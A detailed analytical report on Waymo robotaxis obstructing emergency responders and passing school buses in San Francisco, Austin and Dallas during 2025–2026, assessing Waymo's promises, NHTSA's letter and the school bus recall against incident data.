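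Waymo's published numbers don't show how well its cars handled dark traffic lights, even on the night of the blackout. The company said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 of them, against 1,593 stops, but a car that waited ten minutes at a dark junction and then crossed it could appear in both totals. The useful figures would be the number of requests per 100 dark lights and the time each car waited for an answer. If Waymo published these for 20 December and for the next large outage, outsiders could compare the two. In the meantime, it could replay the evening in simulation with the new setting switched on and publish the length of the queue of requests.

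The alert for a surge in requests is meant to make staff act sooner. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. Waymo had begun calling some cars back at around 3 p.m., but it did so because its own depots had lost power. It also let rides in progress finish instead of cancelling them at once, which Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, defended at the hearing as the safest choice for riders. An alert will not help much if managers still wait an hour to act on it.

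### Whether the city can get through to Waymo

Cooper was much less defensive about the telephone calls, calling Waymo's delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable" and saying the company was committed to making sure it didn't happen again. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quoted him as saying that Waymo had since ensured there was a line "always open for large-scale events". Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute hold with the 30 seconds that a new state law would allow.

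Carroll said that on the night of the blackout, Mayor Lurie reached Waymo's executives "pretty immediately" while dispatchers were on hold. A direct line for large events would therefore fix a real problem. It wouldn't necessarily help a fire crew that finds a single car in front of its station on an ordinary day, because the crew would still have to call the normal hotline.

In March 2026, the month of the hearing, city officials discussed Waymo with NHTSA at a private meeting, describing "backsliding" and cars blocking fire stations. Officials in San Francisco and Austin thought the cars' behaviour and the company's handling of emergencies had improved and then worsened, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management described its communication with the company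 more favourably.

These accounts are compatible, because emergency managers could reach Waymo more easily even while its cars kept getting in firefighters' way. The department had complained publicly about the hotline, so its view that communication had improved is good evidence that Waymo kept that promise, though a record of how quickly Waymo answered calls would be better.

The complaint that Waymo's cars had gotten worse is harder to assess. The people who made it had dealt with the cars for years and had noticed earlier improvements, so it reflects more than a general dislike of robotaxis. But they gave no count of blocked fire stations per mile driven, and Waymo's fleet had grown, so blockages could have increased even if each car performed no worse. Some of the incidents may also have happened before Waymo made its changes. The complaint is weak evidence about the outage software,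 because a car can block a fire station even when the traffic lights are working.

The city also complained that first responders were having to move Waymo's cars. Carroll told the supervisors that they had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company. Waymo's representatives accepted that first responders should be left to their emergency work, but the company offered no target for reducing how often responders had to step in. TechCrunch counted at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo car during an emergency, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

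San Francisco officials later told CNN that police were still frequently called out to stalled robotaxis, according to SFist. Waymo replied that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than 50%, a figure that doesn't cover the cars police have to move. The passenger calls include requests for police to check on riders who have fallen asleep. Halving them would save officers time, and the reduction is one of the few improvements Waymo has quantified.

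### Cars stranded on the Fourth of July

On the evening of 4 July 2026, large crowds gathered in and around the Presidio, a park at the northern tip of San Francisco, to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic as people tried to leave, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Elsewhere, a Waymo car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and an empty one caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

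Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles, while one witness described seeing about 20 stuck. Congestion was a reasonable excuse, since the bridge closure had made traffic worse and people reported being stuck for hours. A human driver in the same jam wouldn't have moved much either. Unlike human drivers, though, Waymo's vehicles rely on a mobile network to get help, and many people in the area had lost phone service.

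Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, pointed to the same two weaknesses as in December. A car without a connection can't get help, and if 100 cars get stuck together, there aren't enough remote workers to free them at once. It isn't clear how many of the cars in the Presidio were waiting for remote assistance and how many were boxed in.

Waymo broke none of its specific promises on the Fourth of July. It said it had fixed the problem that set off the requests in December, but its new software deals with dark traffic lights, which were not the problem in the Presidio. That distinction wouldn't have mattered much to anyone stuck behind the cars. Waymo's promise of more staff might have helped in July, but Waymo gave no number or date, and more staff would not have helped cars without a connection. Afterwards Waymo said it was "committed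 to evaluating and learning from these events", a statement too vague for anyone to show to be false.

### The floods of November 2026

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that at about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Several other Waymos had apparently stalled on the same street. Across town, passenger Edward Frazer had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half on a trip from North Beach to Mission Bay. He wrote that the car had pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer connect to support, probably because too many people were calling.

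In January Waymo had told the CPUC that it was premature to make companies report how long passengers wait for customer support, because there was no sign that waits were generally too long. One rider's experience doesn't prove otherwise, but reported wait times would have shown whether Frazer was unlucky or support had broken down for everyone that morning, much as the first responders' hotline had in December.

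Stopping in front of floodwater may have been the safer option for the car on Oak Street. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and restricted its service in severe weather after its cars drove into flooded streets in several places. A car that stops before the water avoids that danger but can still block the only dry lane.

Waymo paused its service at around 11 a.m. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The pause came about 40 minutes after the video from Oak Street, which looks a little faster than its response to the blackout. But Frazer's trip had started at about 8:50, so some cars may have been having trouble for two hours by then.

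Four days later, on the evening of 22 November, Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service before the rain arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The suspension began at 4 a.m. the next morning and had no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Lurie, who had spent an evening in December 2025 texting the company about blocked streets, thanked it for the decision.

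The pause agreed the night before a storm is the best public evidence that Waymo and the city now coordinate better. The city got no such pause in December 2025, and the promise to improve emergency protocols was too vague to check. A pause also works immediately as an interim remedy, because cars in a depot can't block Oak Street. But it depends on a weather forecast, and the substation fire came without warning. Another fire like it would happen while the fleet was on the road with passengers on board, and the January software would be in use at that scale for the first time.

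## Robotaxis blocking ambulances in Austin, and the federal demand for fixes

Robotaxi companies have time to clear their cars off the streets before a storm, but not before a shooting. For sudden emergencies, Austin relies on its dispatch system to email the companies automatically when it sends a large response to one place. The companies should then set up an emergency geofence, a temporary zone that their cars must leave and may not enter. According to Bray (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, the city expected a 1,000-foot zone for one hour.

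The city needed that zone early on 1 March 2026, when a gunman opened fire at Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street. On 2 March The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 13 people injured, and a week later it reported 15 injured and three killed. Reports of four deaths include the gunman, whom police shot.

### The response on West Sixth Street

Most of this sequence comes from the Austin Chronicle's report of what first responders told a council committee on 29 April, and from a bystander's video that Axios timed. The 57-second arrival comes from Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

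| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:58 a.m. | The first 911 call comes in. Police and paramedics respond within 57 seconds. |
| About 2:06 | A Waymo car stops across Nueces Street and blocks an ambulance, which takes another route. |
| 30 seconds into the video | A police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo. |
| About 1 minute in | The officer gets into the driver's seat. |
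| Nearly 2 minutes in | The officer drives the car into a parking garage. |
| Minutes later | Four or five Waymo cars are stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. |

The car on Nueces Street was on its way to pick up a rider. Waymo said, in Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*, that the car had found the road blocked, begun a U-turn, and "briefly yielded" when the ambulance appeared. Stopping is the right way to yield when a car is at the kerb, but a car that stops halfway through a U-turn blocks the road.

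At Sixth and Guadalupe, the Waymos were facing the right way but did not move. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and they and the police used hand signals to direct the cars south. They tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

Commander Roger Patterson of Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services (EMS) told the meeting that the geofence was also "significantly smaller" than the 1,000-foot radius the city expected. A zone with half the radius covers a quarter of the area, so even a moderate shortfall leaves many more streets open to the cars. Council member Paige Ellis had said in March that Waymo took about 30 minutes to follow the city's instruction to keep its cars away. Waymo said it set up initial zones as soon as it learned of the shooting and enlarged them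 once it understood the scale.

The two accounts may describe the same half hour, with Ellis timing the full zone and Waymo the first small one. The city's published expectation doesn't settle who was at fault for the delay, because it specifies a radius and a duration but no deadline for getting the zone in place. A deadline would have mattered most on 1 March, because crews had removed all the critically injured victims within 24 minutes, according to the EMS chief, Robert Luckritz. A zone that reached full size after 30 minutes would have come too late for them.

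City officials have consistently said that the car on Nueces Street did not harm patients. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* quotes EMS spokesperson Christa Stedman as saying that it "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance", but without a significant impact on patient care or the overall response. This is strong evidence in Waymo's favour, since EMS knew where its ambulances were and had no obvious reason to protect the company. But Stedman was talking about one car and one ambulance, and the officials' reassurance at the April meeting was also about the initial blockage on Nueces. We can't tell from either statement how long the ambulances waited behind the queue at Guadalupe, or whether they had patients on board.

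### What Waymo had said about hand signals

Fifteen months before the shooting, Waymo (2024) said it had worked with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix on features that let its cars notice sirens and emergency vehicles, react in real time when responders gave hand signals, and hand over manual control securely. Waymo had also hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, to review its first-responder programme. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD's closed-course tests confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes.

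The shooting was a much harder test of the same features. Manual control worked. An officer under extreme pressure got into the car within about 30 seconds of scanning the code. San Francisco's firefighters had asked for this in 2023, and Waymo deserves credit for providing it. But hand signals failed repeatedly with several cars.

TÜV SÜD's result may still have been right despite that failure. A car may recognise a trained officer's gesture on an empty course and miss it at 2 a.m. among flashing lights, crowds and other officers waving at other people. Waymo's announcement didn't include the number of trials or the success rate, so a police department reading it in 2024 couldn't have known how much to rely on it.

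Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the April meeting that since July 2023 officers had noticed driverless cars struggling with human traffic control and obeying signals more reliably than they obeyed officers. In August 2023, one officer reported that the cars drove through junctions against directions, or simply stopped, almost every night when police directed traffic for events near the University of Texas. That complaint was about Cruise, which then dominated reports in Austin, so White's dates aren't evidence that Waymo's own cars had been failing for nearly three years. But an operator launching in Austin after 2023 had good reason to test how its cars responded to officers directing traffic.

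Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said the fire department had offered to lay out hoses, set up junctions and give hand signals so that Waymo could work through realistic scenes. Waymo had "yet to take us up on that", he said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. The previous October, a Waymo car had entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck once the hose filled with water.

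Waymo's *First Responders* reports that the company has trained more than 35,000 people from over 150 agencies. The training teaches firefighters how to deal with the car, and it probably helped the officer on Nueces Street. Holmes's drill would instead have tested the car while outsiders watched, and Waymo could have repeated it after each software change.

### What Waymo promised afterwards

In its first statement, Waymo said it was "dedicated to learning from this situation" (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin 6th Street shooting*). On 11 March, five council members signed an open letter inviting the company to a public meeting on 29 April. According to Qadri (2026), in *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles*, Waymo told them on the Friday before the meeting that it would not attend.

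It explained that it had already answered officials' questions and had "substantive conversations" with city and state leaders. It said it had met council members, more than 15 city officials and the highest levels of state government. It had also given officials what it called a detailed and confidential overview of the event, including lessons learned and planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

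This is a reasonable answer to a complaint that Waymo had ignored the city. But the agenda, City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026), shows that the transport department, police, fire and EMS all briefed the committees in public, and the city published their slides. Residents could therefore see what the responders thought had gone wrong, but they couldn't read the document containing Waymo's plans to fix it.

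The public can't check whether Waymo kept the promises in a confidential overview because it doesn't know what they were. Suppose the overview set a five-minute limit for putting geofences in place and Waymo later relaxed it to fifteen. Nobody who hadn't seen the overview would know that Waymo had broken a promise. The officials who received it could compare it with later events, but residents would have to trust those officials as well as Waymo.

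Some of the secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how responders unlock cars or trigger geofences could help someone steal a car or clear a street for a prank. Waymo could keep those procedures private and still publish a deadline for setting up a geofence, or a target for how often its cars obey hand signals.

In its one fairly specific public statement, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that since the shooting it had introduced new geofence requirements for significant events that "match or surpass the city's request". Because the city's request is public, this can be read as a promise of at least 1,000 feet for at least an hour. But Waymo still decides which events are significant, and its statement, like the city's request, sets no deadline.

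Responders could show that Waymo had broken this promise if they found its cars well inside the zone half an hour after the email. Showing that Waymo had kept it would be harder, because only Waymo knows where all its cars were, when it drew the boundary and when the last car left. The city knows only when it sent the email. The state's ban on local regulation stops the city from forcing companies to share data or set up geofences, the Austin Monitor (2023) reported, but Waymo could let the city check by voluntarily sharing those details after each emergency.

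At the April meeting, the city asked all driverless car companies to set up geofences for serious emergencies, join its emergency planning and meet regularly about their progress. It also wanted the state to let the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles restrict a company's operations immediately after a serious crash. That power would not have applied on 1 March, because the cars that blocked the ambulances didn't hit anyone.

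New state rules took effect at the end of May. To get authorisation, an operator must certify that its cars can comply with traffic law and supply a plan telling responders how to deal with the cars. These requirements are useful, but a company can meet both with paperwork alone, and neither obliges it to report how often its cars obstruct ambulances.

### What Austin's incident log can show

Austin's public log of driverless car incidents was the obvious place to look for improvement after March. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, city staff update the log on Mondays and leave out incidents reported only on social media. The entries cover collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions. Staff share what they learn with the companies and state and federal agencies.

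Residents and city workers file many of the reports. Fire and police officials made 31 of the 73 reports the city had tracked by December 2024, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). The log therefore mixes reports of blocked fire engines with complaints from people who dislike seeing the cars on their street. By March 2026, it held 172 reports about Waymo since July 2024, and the city classed 58 of them (33.7%) as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

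Waymo accounted for 19 of the 73 reports in December 2024, so at least 153 of its reports arrived in the following 15 months, or about ten a month compared with one a month before. Waymo also expanded in Austin during that period, so the increase does not show that its cars became ten times worse. It started carrying Uber's customers there, and its local fleet grew from more than 100 cars in August 2025 to a size that Government Technology put at 200 by early 2026.

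The totals also allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after the shooting:

| Period | New reports, all companies | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to early March 2026 | 157 | 2.4 |
| Early March to late April 2026 | 18 | 2.5 |

Reports came in at almost the same rate after Waymo said it was learning from the shooting, but this is only weak evidence that it failed to learn. The period after the statement lasted just seven weeks and had 18 reports, so the true average for a period that long could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 28. The video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance may also have prompted more people to call 311.

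The log also misses events that are easy to recognise, such as collisions. The Texas Tribune wrote that the city recorded two collisions involving driverless cars in 2024, while federal data showed fewer than two dozen in Austin. If the federal number was close to 20, the city recorded about one in ten. There is no federal count of cars ignoring officers, so nobody can estimate how many of those incidents the city misses.

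Austin could get much better evidence from the geofence emails it already sends. Each email marks an emergency where a robotaxi might get in the way, so the city could calculate the share of these emergencies at which one did. After each emergency, the incident commander could record whether a driverless car entered the zone, obstructed a vehicle or ignored a signal, and write "none" if nothing happened. If commanders recorded obstructions at ten of 200 scenes in six months, the rate would be 5%. If they then recorded obstructions at two of the next 200, the rate would have fallen to 1%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

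The reason for the drop in obstructions might still be unclear, since Waymo could have moved its cars away from downtown instead of improving them. That would be good enough for an ambulance crew, and crews would no longer need Waymo's permission to find out whether obstructions had decreased.

### Dallas, and the cars that responders moved

On 28 May 2026, a month after the Austin meeting, a natural gas explosion and fire destroyed much of an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas, killing three people and injuring five. Dallas County Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found an empty Waymo sitting sideways in the street that fire trucks needed. KERA News verified Banda's body camera video in its report *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026).

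Banda urged the car to move, contacted Waymo's support staff and drove it aside after they unlocked it remotely, Audacy reported. The video shows a remote worker first asking for Banda's name, badge number and agency, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Vehicle Blocked Firefighters' Route During Deadly Dallas Apartment Explosion*. Some check is sensible to keep strangers from taking the cars, but at a five-alarm fire every question adds to the delay. Waymo could have agreed with Dallas in advance on a quicker way to identify responders, but in March city officials were still working out their procedures for driverless cars.

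Waymo said the car had been completing a turn and yielding. It gave a similar explanation for Nueces Street, and two cases three months apart suggest that a car partway through a turn stops for an emergency vehicle when it ought to finish the turn. If that is right, a larger geofence would help only where Waymo set it up before the car began to turn, and Waymo would also need to change how the car yields. Its plans for Austin are confidential, so the public can't tell whether they included such a change.

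The Dallas incident also does not show that Waymo broke its geofence promise. Waymo made that promise in response to a request from Austin, whose system sends an automatic email. The car in Dallas was in the way shortly after the explosion, perhaps before anyone could have told Waymo where to draw a boundary.

The Austin shooting was one of six takeovers the technology news site TechCrunch had counted by March, so Dallas would be at least the seventh. Another was during a fire near Redwood City, California, in August 2025. Highway patrol officers were turning traffic around, and a Waymo couldn't follow. Waymo's remote staff couldn't free it, so an employee called 911 and asked officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for its passenger. A highway patrol officer eventually drove it to safety, according to Briefly's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*.

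In Austin an officer moved a car that was blocking an ambulance, whereas in Redwood City Waymo called on public officers to rescue its car, although it has a roadside assistance team. A promise to obstruct responders less wouldn't necessarily reduce such calls, so Waymo would need to count obstructions and calls for help separately.

The six cases found by a news site are a minimum and can't show whether takeovers became rarer as Waymo's fleet grew. Waymo is in a much better position to count takeovers, because in both Austin and Dallas the officer had to contact its staff before driving the car. A monthly total for each city, with the minutes from first contact until the road was clear, would be easy to understand and wouldn't reveal how the software works. Police and fire departments could compare it with their own records.

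### What NHTSA asked the companies to do

On 8 July 2026, four months after the private meeting with city officials, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison sent an open letter to companies developing driverless systems. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) described a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this unacceptable and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases".

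The letter is much more precise about the problem than about the remedy. In it, NHTSA calls on companies to focus their resources immediately on fixing the issue and to prioritize interactions with first responders. The agency says it will schedule meetings "by month's end to hear your solutions". A company could do everything NHTSA asked by attending its meeting, describing its plans and putting more engineers on the problem, even if its cars went on blocking ambulances just as often.

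The deadline is also ambiguous. In *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, Axios interpreted it to mean that companies had until the end of July to explain their fixes. The wording could also mean that NHTSA would schedule the meetings by then and hold them later. The following week, Morrison said the agency planned to meet developers "in the coming weeks", according to Transport Topics (2026).

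The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the letter is not a binding rule, names no company and sets no performance standard. It also doesn't ask for incident counts, a written plan or a delivery date. NHTSA had demanded far more from Waymo in its school bus investigation the year before.

Morrison's letter calls the cars' behaviour a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The letter doesn't call it a safety defect, which obliges a company to file a recall, so the wording may also matter. NHTSA warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that didn't address significant safety concerns. But it had not opened an investigation into the issue when Axios reported on the letter, and it wasn't clear how the agency would penalise a company. Waymo declined to comment.

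There is a case for starting with a letter, which NHTSA could send to every developer at once without first proving a defect in any one company's software. Engineers may also speak more freely in a meeting than in a formal investigation. The agency had begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars, according to its press release *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, but such standards have to be objective enough to test, and writing one for something as varied as a fire scene will take time.

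The letter could have set a provisional target. For example, it could have asked each company to show by 1 October that its cars left 95% of emergency geofences within five minutes of a city's notice. Companies might have missed that target or argued for a better one, but fire departments would have learned more from either response than from an invitation to a meeting.

### What happened after the letter

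By early December 2026, neither NHTSA nor any of the companies appears to have published the solutions that the letter asked for. The public doesn't know which companies met the agency or what they promised to change. The companies may have made good proposals and carried them out, but firefighters who weren't in those meetings can judge only by what they see the cars do.

*Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes an incident shown in a November video from San Francisco. A Waymo tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back the vehicles behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. We can't tell from one video whether such mistakes had become rarer since July, but Waymo had evidently not eliminated them.

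Some politicians wanted stronger measures than a letter. Two days after Morrison sent it, a San Francisco supervisor was pressing for fines on companies whose cars interfere with emergency response, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum safety standards for how driverless cars deal with first responders. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described federal standards for driverless cars as unlikely to pass Congress in that session.

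A fine would give a company a reason to prevent each obstruction, but regulators could impose it only if someone reported the incident. A minimum standard could require the cars to pass a test before they encountered a real emergency, but NHTSA would have to specify in writing what counted as passing.

Firefighters in Portland, Oregon, are trying to get answers before Waymo's service starts there. In July, Waymo was already mapping the city's streets with safety drivers on board, but it had announced no launch date. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) reports that the city council was considering new permit rules, including a cap on fleet size. Texas law doesn't let Austin's council set such rules. Portland's council could lose some of its options if Congress passed the proposed SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state and local bans on driverless passenger cars.

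106.7 The Eagle's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Portland firefighters' union had written to city officials with three demands. The cars must be able to recognise emergency zones before they drive autonomously, they must yield to approaching emergency vehicles, and firefighters must be trained to secure and disable the cars. Waymo has long offered this training, and a fire chief can easily confirm that it took place.

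The demands about the cars' behaviour need a pass mark. Without one, Waymo could truthfully reply that its cars already recognise emergency zones, as it said in 2024 that they recognised hand signals, and the firefighters would be no better informed. Portland could use the drill that Austin's fire department offered, with its own crews choosing the scenes and recording the results. If a car obeyed hand signals in all 60 of 60 varied trials, the firefighters could be fairly confident that it would fail less than 5% of the time in similar conditions. They could also repeat the trials whenever Waymo said it had improved the software.

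## The Waymo school bus recall and the review of whether it worked

NHTSA's July 2026 letter about emergency scenes asked robotaxi companies for solutions without defining what would count as one. The agency has gone further on school buses. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate.

### Why the cars drove on

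Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car blocking a city bus should move so the bus can leave. But when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, the car should stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road.

According to Waymo's recall report, the August 2025 release changed the cars' predictions, and a car that had stopped or was slowing for a school bus could then calculate that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It would prioritize getting out of the way and drive past the stop arm. The fix reversed those priorities, so a car stays where it is until the bus has finished its stop.

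This explanation fits the videos in which a Waymo stops, waits a few seconds and sets off again. It fits less well with other videos that NewsNation described, in which a Waymo drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms and then stopped abruptly alongside. Those cars seem to have reacted to the bus too late, which is a different fault. Waymo's update also improved how its cars behave around school buses in other ways, but the recall report doesn't describe them.

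### From the first incident to the recall

The dates below come from Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's files, NewsNation, and Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software. Most of the fleet gets it in mid-September. |
| 22 September | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case of the fault. |
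| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a video from Atlanta. |
| 29 October | Austin ISD asks Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines. |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a hotfix (an urgent update outside the normal schedule). |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the hotfix and sends Austin ISD its assurance. |
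| 17 November | The last car receives the hotfix. |
| 20 November | Austin ISD demands that Waymo stop driving at school hours. |
| 1 December | Austin ISD records its 20th violation. |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 driving systems. |

Waymo finished updating its fleet eight weeks after the first known case. It could move this quickly because it owns every car and didn't have to wait for customers to install the update.

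Waymo filed the recall 23 days after the last car had received the software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Phil Koopman, who studies driverless cars, wrote that Waymo seemed to have "two failed fixes" (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The recall report describes only one fix, which Waymo installed in November and formally declared in December.

The filing was still useful because it put a description of the fault on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to review later. The agency had pushed for this. On 24 November, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix, whether it would file a recall for it, and whether it had stopped driving at the times when the district had asked it to stop (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

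The Atlanta incident that prompted the federal investigation may not have involved the recalled fault. A Waymo came out of a side turning and drove around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo told the Austin station KXAN that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from there. If so, the problem was that the car couldn't see the signals, and changing its priorities might not have helped.

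### What the bus cameras recorded

The cameras on Austin ISD's 519 buses had recorded 19 violations by the time the district wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Five of them came after Waymo's assurance, so the district concluded that the updates were not working "as intended nor as quickly as required".

The dates support the complaint about speed better than the complaint about the software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that all 19 violations took place by 14 November. The rollout was still three days from completion that day, and if Waymo updated its cars at a steady pace, about half the fleet still lacked the update on 11 November. Waymo could have told the district which software each of the five cars was running.

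The violation on 1 December is much better evidence because it came two weeks after the rollout ended and after Waymo had told the district that the problem was fixed. It showed that the cars were still passing stopped school buses, though they may have been doing so less often.

Waymo's count suggests that the cars had more than one problem. In its recall report, Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had recorded 19 violations by then. Some of the other seven may have happened before most cars had the faulty software, since the district's records go back to the first week of school in August. The 12 also don't include the 1 December violation, which the district had shown Waymo six days before Waymo filed the report, so Waymo evidently hadn't linked that violation to the fault.

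More violations followed, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News. The NTSB then added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. That brings the total to at least 25.

| Period | Violations | School weeks (approximate) | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 17 November 2025 | 19 | 13 | 1.5 |
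| 18 November 2025 to 25 March 2026 | At least 6 | 14 | 0.4 |

If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 200. Waymo's fleet in Austin was also growing, which should have increased the number of violations. The second count is a minimum, but even ten violations would mean that the weekly rate had halved. The November software probably caused much of the drop, but it didn't resolve the issue, and the district understood Waymo to have promised that it would.

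The district and Waymo also ran their own test in early December. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. "After that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News.

A test like this is useful for learning how different buses' lights look to a car's sensors, but it is much too short to show that a fix works. If each car had approached a bus every five minutes, the afternoon would have produced 96 trials. By the 3/n rule, passing all 96 would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and the cars' failure rate on the street was probably already far lower than that.

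### The request to stop driving at school hours

Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and had "respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025)). Axios reported that when Waymo announced the recall, it repeated that it wouldn't suspend service.

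If the updated cars were better than human drivers, as Waymo believed, sending riders back to human-driven cars at school hours could have led to more violations. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did, and the recall report recorded no collisions from the school bus fault.

But Waymo was asking the district to rely on a comparison it hadn't published, and its cars had been caught on camera five more times less than two weeks after it said the updates would help. Waiting would mostly have inconvenienced Waymo and its riders, who had other ways to get to work, while a mistake could have injured a child.

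Waymo also had options short of a full pause. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Waymo could have done either for the two weeks after 17 November. It was more willing to accept limits in a later recall. After its cars drove into closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA.

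### A remote worker's wrong answer

The Waymo that passed a school bus on East Oltorf Street on 12 January 2026 had first stopped for it, as it should have. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the empty car was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus at about 7:55 a.m. and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo.

A fourth human driver went past while the Waymo waited for remote assistance to answer a question it had sent about the bus's signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The Waymo then drove on, and a fifth human driver, who had been waiting behind it, followed.

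The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and is still working out the probable cause, although School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, headlined its report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The worker's answer was certainly wrong, but the NTSB hasn't explained why. The worker may have been careless or had a poor view. The bus had strobing lights, so a brief clip could have shown them between flashes, although that wouldn't explain missing the stop arms.

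Waymo's design also let one mistaken answer send the car past a bus it had correctly stopped for. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus, or make the car wait as long as its cameras detect a stop arm. A wrong "yes" would have delayed the car by only half a minute, so Waymo had good reason to treat "yes" and "no" differently.

The recall's remedy addressed cases where a car moves off without human input. The recall report doesn't mention remote assistance. Even if Waymo installed the remedy on every car and it worked as designed, cars could therefore still pass stopped school buses because remote assistants told them to. NHTSA had seen this possibility almost six weeks before the East Oltorf incident, when it asked Waymo, in an information request of 3 December, to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car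 proceed past a stopped bus.

It isn't publicly known how many of the later violations involved a remote worker. Two days after East Oltorf, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB hasn't published an account of how that happened. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026. The report will include recommendations, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has to follow them.

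### Whether the cars were better than human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. School Bus Fleet cited a 2025 national survey that estimated 39.3 million violations. In Austin, the district mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds between August and late November 2025, so Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of the total.

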